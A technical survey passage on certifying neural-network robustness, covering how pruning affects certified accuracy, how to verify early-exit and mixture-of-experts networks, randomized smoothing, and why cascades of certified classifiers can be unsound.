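Li and colleagues ran a broad comparison with thorough retraining. They used a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, and three sets of small images: FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10. For unstructured pruning, they trained the network, removed 20% of its convolutional weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. After sixteen rounds, about 3% of the weights were left. At every stage, they ran β-CROWN, a predecessor of the competition winner α,β-CROWN, on 200 test images for up to 300 seconds each.

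The methods they compared differ mainly in how they choose what to remove. One of them comes from Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*. It gives every weight an importance score, adjusts the scores to keep the robust training loss low, and deletes the weights that score lowest. The following results are for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. Here the researchers used certified training, which penalizes the network according to bounds on its worst-case behaviour in the ball. Each row gives the stage with the highest certified accuracy:

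| Method | What it removes | Share kept | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 100% | 54.1% | 43.0% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) | Smallest weights | 13% | 61.0% | 50.1% |
| SNIP | Weights that affect the loss least | 4% | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| Taylor pruning | Weights with the least estimated effect | 5% | 59.9% | 47.6% |
| HYDRA | Weights with the lowest learned scores | 11% | 60.5% | 48.3% |
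| IMP with RS Loss | Smallest weights | 13% | 58.6% | 46.3% |
| IMP with NRSLoss | Smallest weights | 21% | 62.2% | 51.2% |
| StructLTH | Channels with the least remaining weight | 55% | 57.5% | 44.6% |
| Network slimming | Channels with the smallest scaling factors | 79% | 59.2% | 47.5% |

The largest gain is 8.2 points, from 43.0% to 51.2%. The study's abstract attributes this figure to "standard training", but the introduction attributes it to certified training. The tables support the introduction, because both results are for auto-LiRPA, a certified training method, and the main tables include no networks that used standard training.

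Ordinary accuracy rose by almost the same amount, 8.1 points. Among the images that each network labels correctly, the certified share was 79% for the dense network and 82% for the best pruned one. So most of the improvement came from the pruned network classifying more images correctly, and only a little from correct answers becoming easier to certify.

The comparison also favours pruning somewhat. Li and colleagues chose the best of many sparsity levels using the same 200 images on which they report results, while the dense network had only one configuration to report. They averaged over five training runs, which reduces the noise but does not remove this advantage.

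The best method in the table uses a modified version of RS Loss. Networks like this one contain batch normalization, which multiplies each channel's values by a learned factor, γ. RS Loss can reduce its penalty simply by shrinking γ, and this interferes with training. The new penalty, NRSLoss, divides by the square of γ and does not pass its training signal back to γ:

−tanh(1 + l · u / γ²)

A neuron that ranges from −1 to 3 gets a penalty of 0.96 if γ is 1, but −0.24 if γ is 2. The method therefore penalizes unstable neurons less in channels with a large γ, which it treats as important. RS Loss left the pruned networks with fewer unstable neurons than NRSLoss did, but these networks were less accurate and received fewer certificates, so minimizing the number of unstable neurons is evidently not the best goal.

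The best gains on the other two datasets were 5.4 points for clothing and 6.3 for house numbers. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius of 8/255, pruning helped little. NRSLoss raised certified accuracy from the dense network's 29.3% to 31.5%, plain magnitude pruning reached 29.8%, and magnitude pruning with RS Loss fell to 28.0%. Pruning also did little to speed up verification unless it removed whole channels, as StructLTH does. At the smaller radius, the verifier took 6.68 seconds per image on the dense network, 6.65 after magnitude pruning, 8.75 after HYDRA and 3.71 after StructLTH.

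Pruning gave much larger gains when the networks were adversarially trained. The dense CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 1.5%, and the verifier spent an average of 279 seconds on each image, close to its 300-second limit. Network slimming raised certified accuracy to 26.0% and cut the average time to 73 seconds, but ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 56.9%, and accuracy under attack from 68.6% to 49.6%. The dense network may well have been robust on many images for which the verifier could not prove it. Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the falling share of unstable neurons. If every neuron were stable, the network would reduce to a linear function, which is too simple to classify photographs well.

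They also report "certified lottery tickets", named after the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that could match it if trained alone from the same starting values. A certified ticket must match the dense network in both ordinary and certified accuracy. At radius 2/255, every method in the table found one. At 8/255, Li and colleagues say most methods did, but only magnitude pruning with NRSLoss reached the dense network's ordinary accuracy of 36.1%. The others fell short by 0.2 to 1.6 points, so this claim depends on how strictly one reads "match".

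Fine-tuning, which continues training from the current weights instead of resetting them, takes less computation but always gave worse certified accuracy, which tended to collapse at the third round of pruning. Resetting the weights requires training the network again after every round, which makes training about sixteen times as long.

### What is left to gain when the dense network is good

The dense network in that study was weak by current standards. It reached 43.0% certified accuracy, while a dense network in the 2026 verification competition reached 66.04% at the same radius on a larger set of test images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that others had done much better and explain that their verifier could not fit larger networks in memory.

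Xu and Singh started from a stronger baseline, a network trained with SABR. This certified training method finds an input in the perturbation ball that nearly fools the network, then computes interval bounds for a small box around that input instead of the whole ball, which keeps the bounds from growing too loose during training. Xu and Singh then pruned the trained network by removing either whole structures or individual weights.

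Their own method, CACTUS, prepares the network for pruning in advance. For each batch of training images, it makes a pruned copy with a randomly chosen share of the weights removed, between 25% and 75%. It computes the loss for the full network and for the copy, and updates the shared weights to reduce the average. An engineer can then choose how much to prune after training, without retraining. Xu and Singh also reran HYDRA and the NRSLoss method, starting from SABR networks. In the certified accuracies below, for CIFAR-10, the lower figure in each range is for structured pruning:

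| Radius | Removed | SABR | HYDRA | NRSLoss | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 62.83% | 61.45% | 61.26% | 61.90% |
| 2/255 | 50% | 56.87–58.08% | 62.16% | 61.24% | 62.57–63.16% |
| 2/255 | 70% | 54.92–57.27% | 61.29% | 61.88% | 61.63–64.74% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 35.13% | 29.12% | 30.44% | 34.76% |
| 8/255 | 50% | 33.62–34.52% | 31.27% | 30.48% | 34.25–34.74% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22.38–31.73% | 26.31% | 30.56% | 30.41–32.46% |

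Pruning the SABR network without preparation lowered its certified accuracy in every case, and removing structures lowered it more than removing individual weights. With preparation, a pruned network did best at the smaller radius, about two points above the best dense one, but the dense SABR network was still best at the larger radius. The values in the NRSLoss column are almost constant, so the eight-point gain did not reappear with a stronger starting point. However, other researchers produced these NRSLoss results on a different network, and they describe their reproduction as a best effort.

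Some of the advantages of CACTUS over SABR are smaller than the variation between training runs, which is about one point. At radius 8/255 with half the individual weights removed, CACTUS scores 34.74% and SABR 34.52%. With structured pruning at 70%, CACTUS scores 30.41% and SABR 22.38%, a gap much too large to be explained by that variation. CACTUS takes longer to train, at 416 minutes against 296.

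Very heavy pruning lowers certified accuracy even with retraining. Sehwag and colleagues tested two sizes of network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, using another certified training method, CROWN-IBP, and fine-tuning after each cut. The larger network's certified accuracy was 45.5% before pruning, 47.0% with 90% of its weights removed, 46.2% with 95% removed, and 39.4% with 99% removed. The smaller network's was 42.0% before pruning, and 42.9%, 40.0% and 29.5% at the same three pruning levels. The larger network could apparently lose more of its weights before accuracy fell, which fits the idea that light pruning helps by removing excess capacity.

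At the same radius, CACTUS falls to 35.23% at 90% pruning and 18.45% at 99%, well below what HYDRA achieved on the larger network five years earlier. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but it suggests that one round of training can't replace fine-tuning at these levels, especially as CACTUS never trains on copies with more than 75% removed. The CACTUS figures also need some caution, because the reported advantage over SABR is exactly 2.78 points at 90%, 95% and 99%, and another table in the paper lists the results for 50% pruning as those of the unpruned SABR network.

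In one HYDRA experiment, ordinary magnitude pruning at 99% left a CIFAR-10 network with 10.0% standard accuracy and 10.0% certified accuracy. A network that gives every image the same label would also get these scores, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels. Such a network is useless as a classifier, but it is perfectly robust and therefore trivial to certify.

Certificates based on randomized smoothing tolerated pruning better. For one large network, Sehwag and colleagues report certified accuracies of 63.3% before pruning, 63.0% with 90% of its weights removed, 62.5% with 95% removed and 56.0% with 99% removed. They also searched a network trained only against attacks for the half of its weights that would do best under smoothing, without changing their values. This half had a certified accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 61.1% for a full network of the same design trained specifically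 for smoothing.

It is less clear which weights to remove. In the original CROWN-IBP experiments on images of house numbers, with 99% of weights pruned, HYDRA scored 42.8% and magnitude pruning 38.2%. When Li and colleagues reran that experiment with the released code, magnitude pruning scored higher, with 47.47% to HYDRA's 44.14%.

### Choosing sparsity to suit the verifier

Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, sparsify a network after training, by solving an optimization problem for each layer in turn. The solver looks for new weights with the smallest total absolute value, under three conditions that must hold for every image in a validation set:

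- each neuron in the layer stays within a set tolerance of its old value;
- each neuron in that layer and the later ones stays on or stays off, as before;
- the network still gives the right label, if desired by a minimum margin.

Fixing which neurons are on makes the problem linear, so a standard solver can handle it. Even with a tolerance of zero, some weights can still change, because each neuron in the first layer of a digit classifier has 784 incoming weights and the 200 validation images can't determine all of them.

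For a digit classifier with eight layers of 200 neurons, the verifier ERAN proved robustness for 22.5% of test images before this treatment and 80% after it, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.01. The average checking time fell from 16 seconds to 11. The gains were largest in cases where the verifier could certify almost nothing on the original network. On networks that detect epileptic seizures from brain recordings, verifiers certified up to 24 times as many samples, while average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5%.

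An exact verifier can show how much of such a gain is real robustness. Baninajjar and colleagues ran one on their smallest network, with up to ten minutes per image. They checked 200 images against nine possible wrong labels each, 1,800 cases in all:

| Original network | Sparse version robust | Sparse version not robust | Sparse version timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Not robust | 269 | 275 | 261 |
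| Timed out | 927 | 0 | 27 |

In 269 cases, the verifier found a counterexample for the original network and proved the sparse one robust, so the treatment made the network more robust as well as easier to check. The verifier never found the reverse. The 927 cases that went from a timeout to a proof could be due to either effect. The "hard robustness guarantees" in the paper's subtitle cover only the label and the margin at the validation images themselves, so a verifier must still check the ball around every input.

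The same study found that digit networks were no easier to certify after ordinary pruning, which removed the smallest weights in each layer. This held with anywhere from 10% to 90% of the weights removed, although the networks were still accurate. Ugare and colleagues had pruned them for their experiments on reusing proofs. In the seizure study, removing small weights did help, though much less than the optimization did.

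### Is there a proof that pruning never hurts?

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) presents what looks like such a proof for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The network that chooses the actions is called a policy, and its value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. At every step, an adversary may shift what the policy observes by a distance of up to ε, without changing the real state of the world.

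Their Theorem 3.1 limits how much value an attack can destroy:

value without attack − value under the worst attack ≤ α · c · L · ε

Here α depends on the size of the rewards and the discount factor, and c depends on how the policy turns the network's output into actions. L is an upper limit on how far the output can move per unit of distance the input moves. For ReLU networks, L is calculated by taking the smaller of two measures of each layer's weight matrix and multiplying the results across layers. The first measure is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The second is the square root of the largest row sum times the largest column sum, where both sums use the weights' absolute values.

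Setting a weight to zero can't increase either measure, so it can't increase L. But L is only an upper limit, so the abstract's stronger claim that "pruning never makes the policy less robust" does not follow.

The gap between the two statements already appears in a single layer. The greatest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector is its spectral norm, and deleting a weight can increase it. Consider

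W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

This matrix lengthens every vector by a factor of exactly 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero makes it lengthen some vectors by a factor of 1.62, because the removed weight had been cancelling part of the other weights' effect, much as the three negative weights did in the earlier example. The measure in the theorem falls from 2 to 1.73, so the limit improves even though the layer becomes more sensitive. Pedley and colleagues use these measures because pruning is sure to reduce them. They also derive a sharper limit, based on how the network behaves near each state, and acknowledge that pruning may increase it.

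The theorem's limit is also far too loose to guarantee anything in the paper's experiments. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible reward for one step. But the total value of any policy lies within 100 times that reward on either side of zero, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200 times that reward. The theorem therefore gives a useful limit only if c · L · ε is below about 0.01. In the one-legged hopping robot task, c is about 4 and ε is 0.075, so L would have to be below 0.034, and a policy with so small an L would barely respond to what it observes. The proof also assumes that the adversary's changes lie within straight-line distance ε, whereas the experiments allow a larger set of changes, in which every coordinate can change by ε at once.

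Even a tight limit of this kind would not guarantee good performance, because it covers only the loss caused by an attack. A policy with all its weights removed ignores its observations, so the adversary can't make it perform worse, but it also can't do its task. A later theorem in the paper adds a term for the performance lost to pruning itself, which can grow as more weights are removed.

The experiments measure rewards under four kinds of attack and do not compute certificates. In the hopping task, robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which performance without attacks began to decline. A simulated running robot maintained its performance without attacks until about 70% of the weights were removed. For a two-legged walker, robustness rose at first, then collapsed when more than 50% were removed.

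Most combinations of task and pruning method beat the dense policy under attack at their best sparsity level, some by more than 60% in the harshest comparison. The walker was the main exception. One variant of magnitude pruning, even at its best level, earned 0.90 times the dense policy's reward without an attack and 0.81 times in the worst case under attack. For the worst of that variant's five training runs, averaged over the attacks, the ratio was 0.22.

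## What must a verifier prove when the input decides which parts of the network run?

A network with early exits or expert routing, unlike a pruned network, can run different computations on different inputs. A verifier must establish which computations the inputs in the ball can trigger and which label each computation gives.

Albarghouthi defines a piecewise linear function as one that applies different formulas on separate regions, which together cover every possible input. A gated network fits the same description, with a whole network in place of each formula. Let G_ρ be the set of inputs that take route ρ, and let f_ρ be the calculation along that route. Then

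N(x) = f_ρ(x) whenever x is in G_ρ

The gates set the regions. Each f_ρ is also defined outside its region, but the network never returns the values it takes there. Most of the difficulties in this section come from mistaking those values for real outputs.

A network with one input number, two labels and one early exit shows this. The input ball contains all x within 0.1 of 0.5. The exit's confidence is x + 0.35 in label A and 0.65 − x in label B, and the threshold is 0.9. Inputs above 0.55 therefore leave early with A. No input in the ball leaves early with B, because the confidence in B never exceeds 0.25. Inputs of 0.55 or less continue to the final layer, where A's margin over B is 0.58 − x.

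### The output can jump at a gate

At x = 0.55 the confidence in A is exactly 0.9, so the input continues to the final layer, where A leads by 0.03. A slightly larger input takes the early exit, where A leads by 0.8. A's lead in the network's output therefore jumps from 0.03 to 0.8, although it changes gradually along each route.

This matters for certificates based on a function's Lipschitz constant, which limits its sensitivity, like L in the pruning theorem. For an ordinary network, dividing the margin at the centre of the ball by the margin's Lipschitz constant gives a radius within which the label can't change. With a gate, the same calculation can give a false certificate. Suppose that the exit's confidence in B instead of A is x + 0.35, and that A's final margin is 0.65 − x. At x = 0.5, the input continues to the final layer and gets label A with a margin of 0.15. The final margin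 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the calculated radius is 0.15. But the input 0.56, which is within that radius, leaves early with label B. The network is therefore not robust over the ball, even though both branches are smooth and the final output alone is robust there.

The jump also affects the margin rule for compressed networks, which assumes that compression moves no score by more than δ. If the exit threshold is 0.9 and rounding lowers an input's confidence from 0.901 to 0.899, the input continues to a later layer, and the returned scores may change by far more than the rounding error. The rule can still work if δ covers the difference between the branches or if the proof shows that rounding flips no gate.

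Some gates avoid the jump by reducing a branch's contribution to zero before switching it off, as ReLU does, but the usual way of selecting experts does not. Suppose two experts are nearly tied for the last open slot in a layer, each would have weight 0.2 if selected, and their outputs are 5 and −5. When the selection switches from one to the other, the layer's output changes by 0.2 × 10 = 2, however small the change in the input.

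### Two ways to prove robustness

A verifier can try to prove route stability, meaning that the gates send every input in the ball along the same route as the centre. If it succeeds, it only has to prove that one ordinary fixed network gives all those inputs the same label.

In the example, this proof works up to a radius of 0.05. All inputs from 0.45 to 0.55 continue to the final layer, where A's margin is at least 0.03. At any larger radius, some inputs exit early, so route stability fails and the proof no longer applies. The network may still be robust, since both routes may give the same label.

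The alternative is to allow several routes and check each of them on its own inputs. The verifier must show that

for every route ρ, and every x in both the ball and G_ρ, f_ρ(x) has the right label

This is the definition of robustness split by region, so it holds for every robust network. At radius 0.1, inputs above 0.55 exit early with A, and inputs from 0.4 to 0.55 reach the final layer, where A's margin is at least 0.03. The network is therefore robust at this radius, and the same argument works up to a radius of at least 0.15, three times the radius that route stability allows.

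A verifier can work without the exact regions. It can check a branch on a larger set than the branch handles, and a SAFE answer will still be correct. This loses precision, sometimes too much, as the next example shows.

### Why the gate conditions must be part of the query

Suppose an engineer uses a verifier to check only whether the final layer outputs A throughout the ball. The verifier finds x = 0.59, where the margin is −0.01, and returns UNSAFE. This counterexample is spurious because the network exits early on that input with label A and never runs the final layer. Elboher and colleagues describe the same problem for early-exit networks in general, where a rival label can win at a later exit even though the right label has already won at an earlier one.

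Running the real network on 0.59 exposes this counterexample as false, but does not prove that the network is robust. For that, the query has to ask for an input that both reaches the final layer and gets the wrong label there:

x + 0.35 ≤ 0.9 and 0.58 − x ≤ 0

The first condition requires x to be at most 0.55 and the second requires it to be at least 0.58, so no such input exists. If the final margin is x − 0.45 instead, the second condition becomes x ≤ 0.45, and the input 0.42 satisfies both. Its exit confidence is 0.77, so it continues to the final layer and gets label B. This is a real counterexample, so the whole network is not robust.

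The same requirement can be stated positively. For every x in the ball, either the exit returns A or the final layer prefers A:

x − 0.55 > 0 or 0.58 − x > 0

Neither inequality holds for the whole ball, so a verifier that checks them separately will fail. But the two quantities add up to 0.03 for every x, so at least one is always positive, which proves the property. Realistic networks may need a weighted sum and looser bounds, but the verifier still has to consider the gate and the branch together.

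A verifier can also split the ball until one of the two inequalities holds throughout each piece. Halving repeatedly, it needs three splits:

| Inputs | Lowest exit confidence in A | Lowest final margin for A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.75 | −0.02 | Split |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 | Proved by the final layer |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.85 | −0.02 | Split |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.03 | Proved by the final layer |
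| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.90 | −0.02 | Split |
| 0.55 to 0.575 | 0.90 | 0.005 | Proved by the final layer |
| 0.575 to 0.6 | 0.925 | −0.02 | Proved by the exit |

The verifier doesn't have to split exactly where the gate switches, because the final layer also gives the right label for inputs a little above 0.55. If the branches agreed only up to the switch, the verifier would keep splitting the pieces next to it without ever settling them.

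Input splitting suits problems with few inputs. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so verifiers usually split unstable neurons instead. But the worked example has no ReLU neurons, so a verifier that could split only neurons would have nothing to split.

With several exits and many labels, the positive form becomes a list of conditions. For each exit and each wrong label, either the right label has passed the threshold at an earlier exit, or the wrong label does not pass it at this one. For the final layer and each wrong label, either the right label has passed the threshold at some exit, or its final score is higher than the wrong label's. No condition needs to mention wrong labels that passed the threshold earlier, since the network would already have failed. Two exits and ten labels give 3 × 9 = 27 conditions.

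Together, the regions must also cover every input. In the rule that Elboher and colleagues adopt, an input exits early only if its confidence is strictly above the threshold. Their formula for the later exits covers only inputs for which the right label's confidence is strictly below the threshold, so it omits inputs for which that confidence is exactly 0.9, the threshold itself. Few real inputs will have exactly this confidence, but a proof has to cover them, and changing "<" to "≤" fixes this.

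### How many routes are there?

A network with k early exits has k + 1 routes, because an input either leaves at one of those exits or reaches the end. That is few enough for a verifier to check each route separately.

If a network has c gates that each switch a channel on or off, it has up to 2ᶜ routes. For 64 gates, that is about 18 quintillion. Inputs in the ball may take far fewer, since a gate that stays on or stays off for all of them adds no routes. If only five gates can switch, there are at most 32 combinations. This resembles the count of unstable ReLU neurons, but the gap between an unstable ReLU's upper and lower bounding lines shrinks towards zero as its input range does. For an on/off switch, the gap remains the full height of the jump as long as the range contains the threshold.

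Selecting experts gives much larger numbers. There are 487,635 ways to choose 4 experts out of 60, and the layer chooses separately for every token, so two tokens have about 238 billion possible combinations in one layer. Further layers multiply the total.

Proving route stability avoids the enumeration. To show that the same four experts are always selected, a verifier has to prove only that each of the four scores higher than each of the other 56, which takes 4 × 56 = 224 comparisons per token and layer. But the selection has to be stable for every token at every layer. If each selection were stable with an independent probability of 99%, 20 tokens passing through 24 layers would all keep their experts less than 1% of the time.

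Stable routes may be much rarer in practice. *CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing words in short film reviews changed the selected experts for more than half the tokens in two language models. Its method therefore requires only that the selected experts stay within a larger pool. Replacing words is a larger change than moving each pixel slightly, so these figures don't show how stable routes are in a small ball of images.

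### What today's tools can express

A verifier for gated networks has to handle conditions joined by "or", and nested conditions. It usually also has to handle softmax, which converts scores into confidences, for early exits, and top-k selection, which picks the k highest scores, for mixtures of experts.

Softmax preserves the order of scores, so a verifier can determine which experts the gate selects by comparing their raw scores. It still needs softmax if the layer uses the resulting weights to combine the experts' outputs. If an early exit requires a confidence above 0.9 and there are two labels, the network exits exactly when one score leads the other by more than ln 9 (about 2.20). With ten labels, it exits if the top score leads every other score by more than ln 81 (about 4.39), and does not exit if the top score leads at least one other score by ln 9 or less. A tool that handles only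 linear comparisons can therefore settle many exit decisions, but not those that fall between these two bounds.

*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier that works on a set of constraints, which users can write by hand. Its main procedure is complete for linear and piecewise linear constraints, including those that require a choice between cases. This completeness does not extend to an exact softmax threshold, because softmax is not piecewise linear. Writing constraints by hand is laborious, but it lets users encode unusual architectures. Wu and colleagues report that researchers did this for Decima, a network that schedules computing jobs. For most of the job profiles they examined, the researchers proved that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating its requirements, and they found violations for some others.

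α,β-CROWN has changed recently. In December 2025 Elboher and colleagues wrote that it could not encode the nested "and" conditions they needed, although Marabou could. They replaced each query with a collection of smaller ones, one for each condition. If the verifier checks each of these over the whole ball, the workaround is sound but can miss true properties. In the worked example, 0.5 satisfies the condition for reaching the final layer and 0.59 satisfies the condition for a wrong final label, so neither check alone proves anything.

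*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026) describes a version of the verifier that accepts any mixture of "and" and "or". It rewrites the property as a list of clauses that must all hold, each made up of alternatives joined by "or". For example, "if the input reaches the final layer, then A wins there" becomes "the input leaves early, or A wins". During branch and bound, a piece of the ball passes a clause as soon as the bounds prove any one of its alternatives, as in the table above.

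The network must be a finite graph without loops, and it must return a single list of numbers. An engineer can meet these requirements by making the graph compute every exit, putting all the exits' scores in one list, and writing the gates into the property. This is feasible because auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds, can bound any node in the graph. It also has an algorithm that uses constraints on the outputs to tighten the bounds, much as the sum of 0.03 did in the example. Luna, a newer bound propagator that LeCates and Wu (2026) describe, also takes graphs without loops, and its output constraints are linear.

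VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries, has changed too. A VNN-LIB file states a property, and a separate ONNX file stores the network. The first version already had "and" and "or", but assumed one network with one input and one output. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced support for multiple networks, multiple outputs and hidden layers, so a query can now refer directly to an exit's scores or to a gate halfway through the network. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, note that engineers previously had to merge several models into one file for verification, which then differed from the files they deployed. Gated networks still have a similar mismatch if the verified graph runs every branch and the deployed program skips some of them.

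The following table summarizes what each tool or format offers:

| Requirement | Marabou 2.0 (2024) | α,β-CROWN (May 2026) | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" and nested conditions | Yes | Yes, after rewriting | Yes |
| Softmax | Outside the complete procedure | Yes, using bounds | Only inside the network file |
| Top-k selection | As comparisons | As comparisons; no top-k in the published list | As comparisons |

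Li and colleagues publish only a partial list of the operators that α,β-CROWN supports, so the tool may support top-k even though the list omits it. A verifier may also reject a valid VNN-LIB query, because Roy and colleagues allow tools to support only parts of the language, provided they report which parts. The VNN-LIB project has since built a database of these reports, which engineers can search for a verifier that supports the operators they need.

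VNN-LIB 2.0 also requires users to declare whether a query's numbers are floating-point or real. Choosing real numbers lets the verifier ignore rounding, but its answers may then be unsound. This matters more than usual for a gated network, because a tiny rounding error can change which parts of the network run.

### Computation that repeats until it settles

Fixed-point networks, also called deep equilibrium models, repeat a layer until its output almost stops changing. They have no set number of steps, and the number can differ between inputs, so an engineer can't write out all the steps in advance, although this is possible for the simpler loops that Albarghouthi describes.

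Take a layer that starts at z = 0 and repeatedly applies

z ← max(0, 0.5z + x)

with x again between 0.4 and 0.6. It stops once a step changes z by less than 0.008. Inputs below 0.512 need seven steps and the others need eight, so even this small ball contains two routes.

A verifier can bound the value the steps settle on without following each step. Suppose z lies between 0.8 and 1.2. After one more step, z is at least 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8 and at most 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, so it stays in this range. For a given x, each step also halves the distance between any two starting values, so every start leads to the same settled value, which must also lie in this range. If the margin for the right label is z − 0.7, it is at least 0.1 at the settled value.

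The program stops slightly before it gets there. Each step at least halves the remaining distance, so the distance left at the end is at most the size of the last step, which is below 0.008. The returned value therefore has a margin above 0.092, regardless of how many steps the program took.

The argument needs both parts. The rule z ← max(0, 1 − z) also keeps z between 0 and 1, but starting from 0 it alternates between 1 and 0 forever, so the network never produces an answer. Designers can prevent this by limiting the weights of the repeated layer so that each step brings any two values closer together.

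The check covers a single step, so the verifier needs no loop. It can treat x and the current z as two inputs to an ordinary network and prove that the next z stays in the range. Controllers call for similar reasoning, because they act on a system again and again. In their tutorial, Li and colleagues use a function V that is zero at the system's resting state and positive elsewhere. For every state x in a box, with next state g(x), they verify that

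(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) stays in the box) or V(x) ≥ ρ

Here κ is a small positive fraction. The last alternative exempts states with V at or above a chosen limit ρ. From any other state in the box, each step reduces V by at least the fraction κ, so the system approaches rest. As before, proving this for one step covers any number of steps.

### Why randomized smoothing can ignore the routes

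Randomized smoothing avoids all this because its theorem refers only to the base network's answers. Consider the set of all inputs to which the network gives label A. Gates may give this set a very complicated shape, but the theorem holds for a set of any shape. With normally distributed noise of strength σ, if a share p of the noisy copies gets label A, then moving the original input by a distance d leaves A with a share of at least

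Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share, reversing Φ⁻¹. With p = 0.90 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.25 leaves A with at least 78% of the vote. The bound reaches 50% at a distance of 0.64, the radius calculated earlier for the same figures. Neither the number of routes nor the size of the jumps between them appears in the formula.

A similar method works for text, with masking in place of numerical noise. Suppose a review has 20 tokens, and each copy keeps two at random and masks the rest. If an attacker replaces four tokens, 120 of the 190 possible masks, or 63%, hide all four. With those masks, the network receives the same text as before, so it selects the same experts and gives the same answer. Only the other 37% of the votes can change, so a label that began with 90% of the vote keeps at least 53% and still wins. With five replaced tokens, the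 lower limit falls to 45%, which is below half, so the certificate covers up to four.

The smoothed classifier that Wang and colleagues define depends only on the labels that the base model returns, and a model that selects different experts for different inputs is still one fixed function from inputs to labels. They nevertheless argue that smoothing assumes a fixed computation, and that routing therefore makes its certificates unreliable. In one experiment, they found successful attacks on more than 30% of the ordinary certificates, but changes of route alone can't explain how a correct certificate for the smoothed classifier could fail.

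The masking argument requires the network to always give the same answer for the same input. This can fail if the router's choices also depend on other users' inputs in the same batch.

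## Do certified parts make a certified whole?

A network built from certified parts is not necessarily certified as a whole. The clearest evidence comes from a design that tries several certified networks in order and returns the first answer that has a certificate. This design appeared to raise certified accuracy by as much as 32 points. Four years later, an attack produced counterexamples to most of its certificates on some tasks, because the designers had certified each network but not the choice between them.

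### Trying certified networks in order

Wong, Metzen and colleagues proposed this cascade in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) to fix a problem with certified training. Training against worst-case bounds penalizes weights so heavily that many shrink to zero, leaving much of the network's capacity unused. They therefore train a series of networks. The first learns from all the training images, and each later one learns only from the images that no earlier network can certify.

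To classify a new image, the cascade runs the first network and then a verifier on it. If the verifier proves that the whole ball gets one label, the cascade returns that label. Otherwise it tries the second network, and so on. If every verifier fails, it returns "no certificate" instead of a label.

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, reported certified accuracy rose from 53.9% for a single residual network to 63.6% for the cascade. On handwritten digits, at radius 1.58 measured by straight-line distance, it rose from 43.5% to 75.6%. Ordinary accuracy fell, from 68.3% to 64.1% on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues expected this, because a cascade that answers only when it has a certificate brings ordinary and certified accuracy closer together.

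### How two true certificates can contradict each other

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, proved that a cascade can be unsound even when the verifier for each of its networks is sound. Their proof needs only two networks and two inputs:

1. At an input x, the first network has no certificate and the second has one for label y. The cascade returns y and reports it as certified.
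2. At another input x′ in the ball around x, the first network has a certificate for a different label, y′.
3. The cascade therefore stops at the first network on x′ and returns y′, so its answer changes within the ball.

A small example shows that this can easily happen. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1 and the radius is 0.1. Network 1 outputs A for inputs up to 0.5 and B for larger inputs. Network 2 always outputs A.

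| Input | Network 1 | Network 2 | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | B, no certificate | A, certified | A, "certified" |
| 0.61 | B, certified | A, certified | B, "certified" |

At 0.59, network 1 has no certificate because its ball reaches down to 0.49, where its answer is A. At 0.61, the ball starts at 0.51, so the certificate for B is correct. Network 2's certificates are correct too. Yet the cascade gives different labels to these two inputs, which are 0.02 apart, while reporting that neither label can change within 0.1. The failure also occurs starting from 0.61, where network 1 answers, because a small step down switches the decision to network 2.

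The certificate at 0.59 shows that network 2 answers A throughout the ball, but not that the cascade uses network 2 throughout it. Certifying the cascade also requires a proof, missing here, that its gate chooses the same network throughout the ball (route stability), or that every network it might choose there gives the same label. The gate is hard to analyse because its choice depends on whether a verifier succeeds. Certifying it would require predicting the verifier's result at every input in the ball.

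### What the attack found

Mangal and colleagues built an attack from the proof and ran it on cascades of two to seven networks that Wong and colleagues had published. The attack first finds the networks whose answers at x differ from the cascade's. It then searches the ball for an input where one of these networks has a certificate and no earlier network does. Running the verifiers at every step would be slow, so the attack uses the networks' scores instead, raising the target network's score for the label it predicts and pushing the earlier networks' scores towards a tie. A counterexample counts only if the real cascade changes its answer.

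The table below covers six of the fifteen cascades attacked. The fourth column gives the share of correct, supposedly certified answers for which the attack found a counterexample.

| Images and radius | Best single network, certified | Cascade, claimed | Claims refuted | Cascade accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54% | 96.33% | 88.71% | 11.17% |
| Digits, 0.3 per pixel | 56.21% | 65.41% | 88.87% | 7.67% |
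| Digits, 1.58 straight-line | 43.96% | 74.50% | 51.95% | 35.81% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
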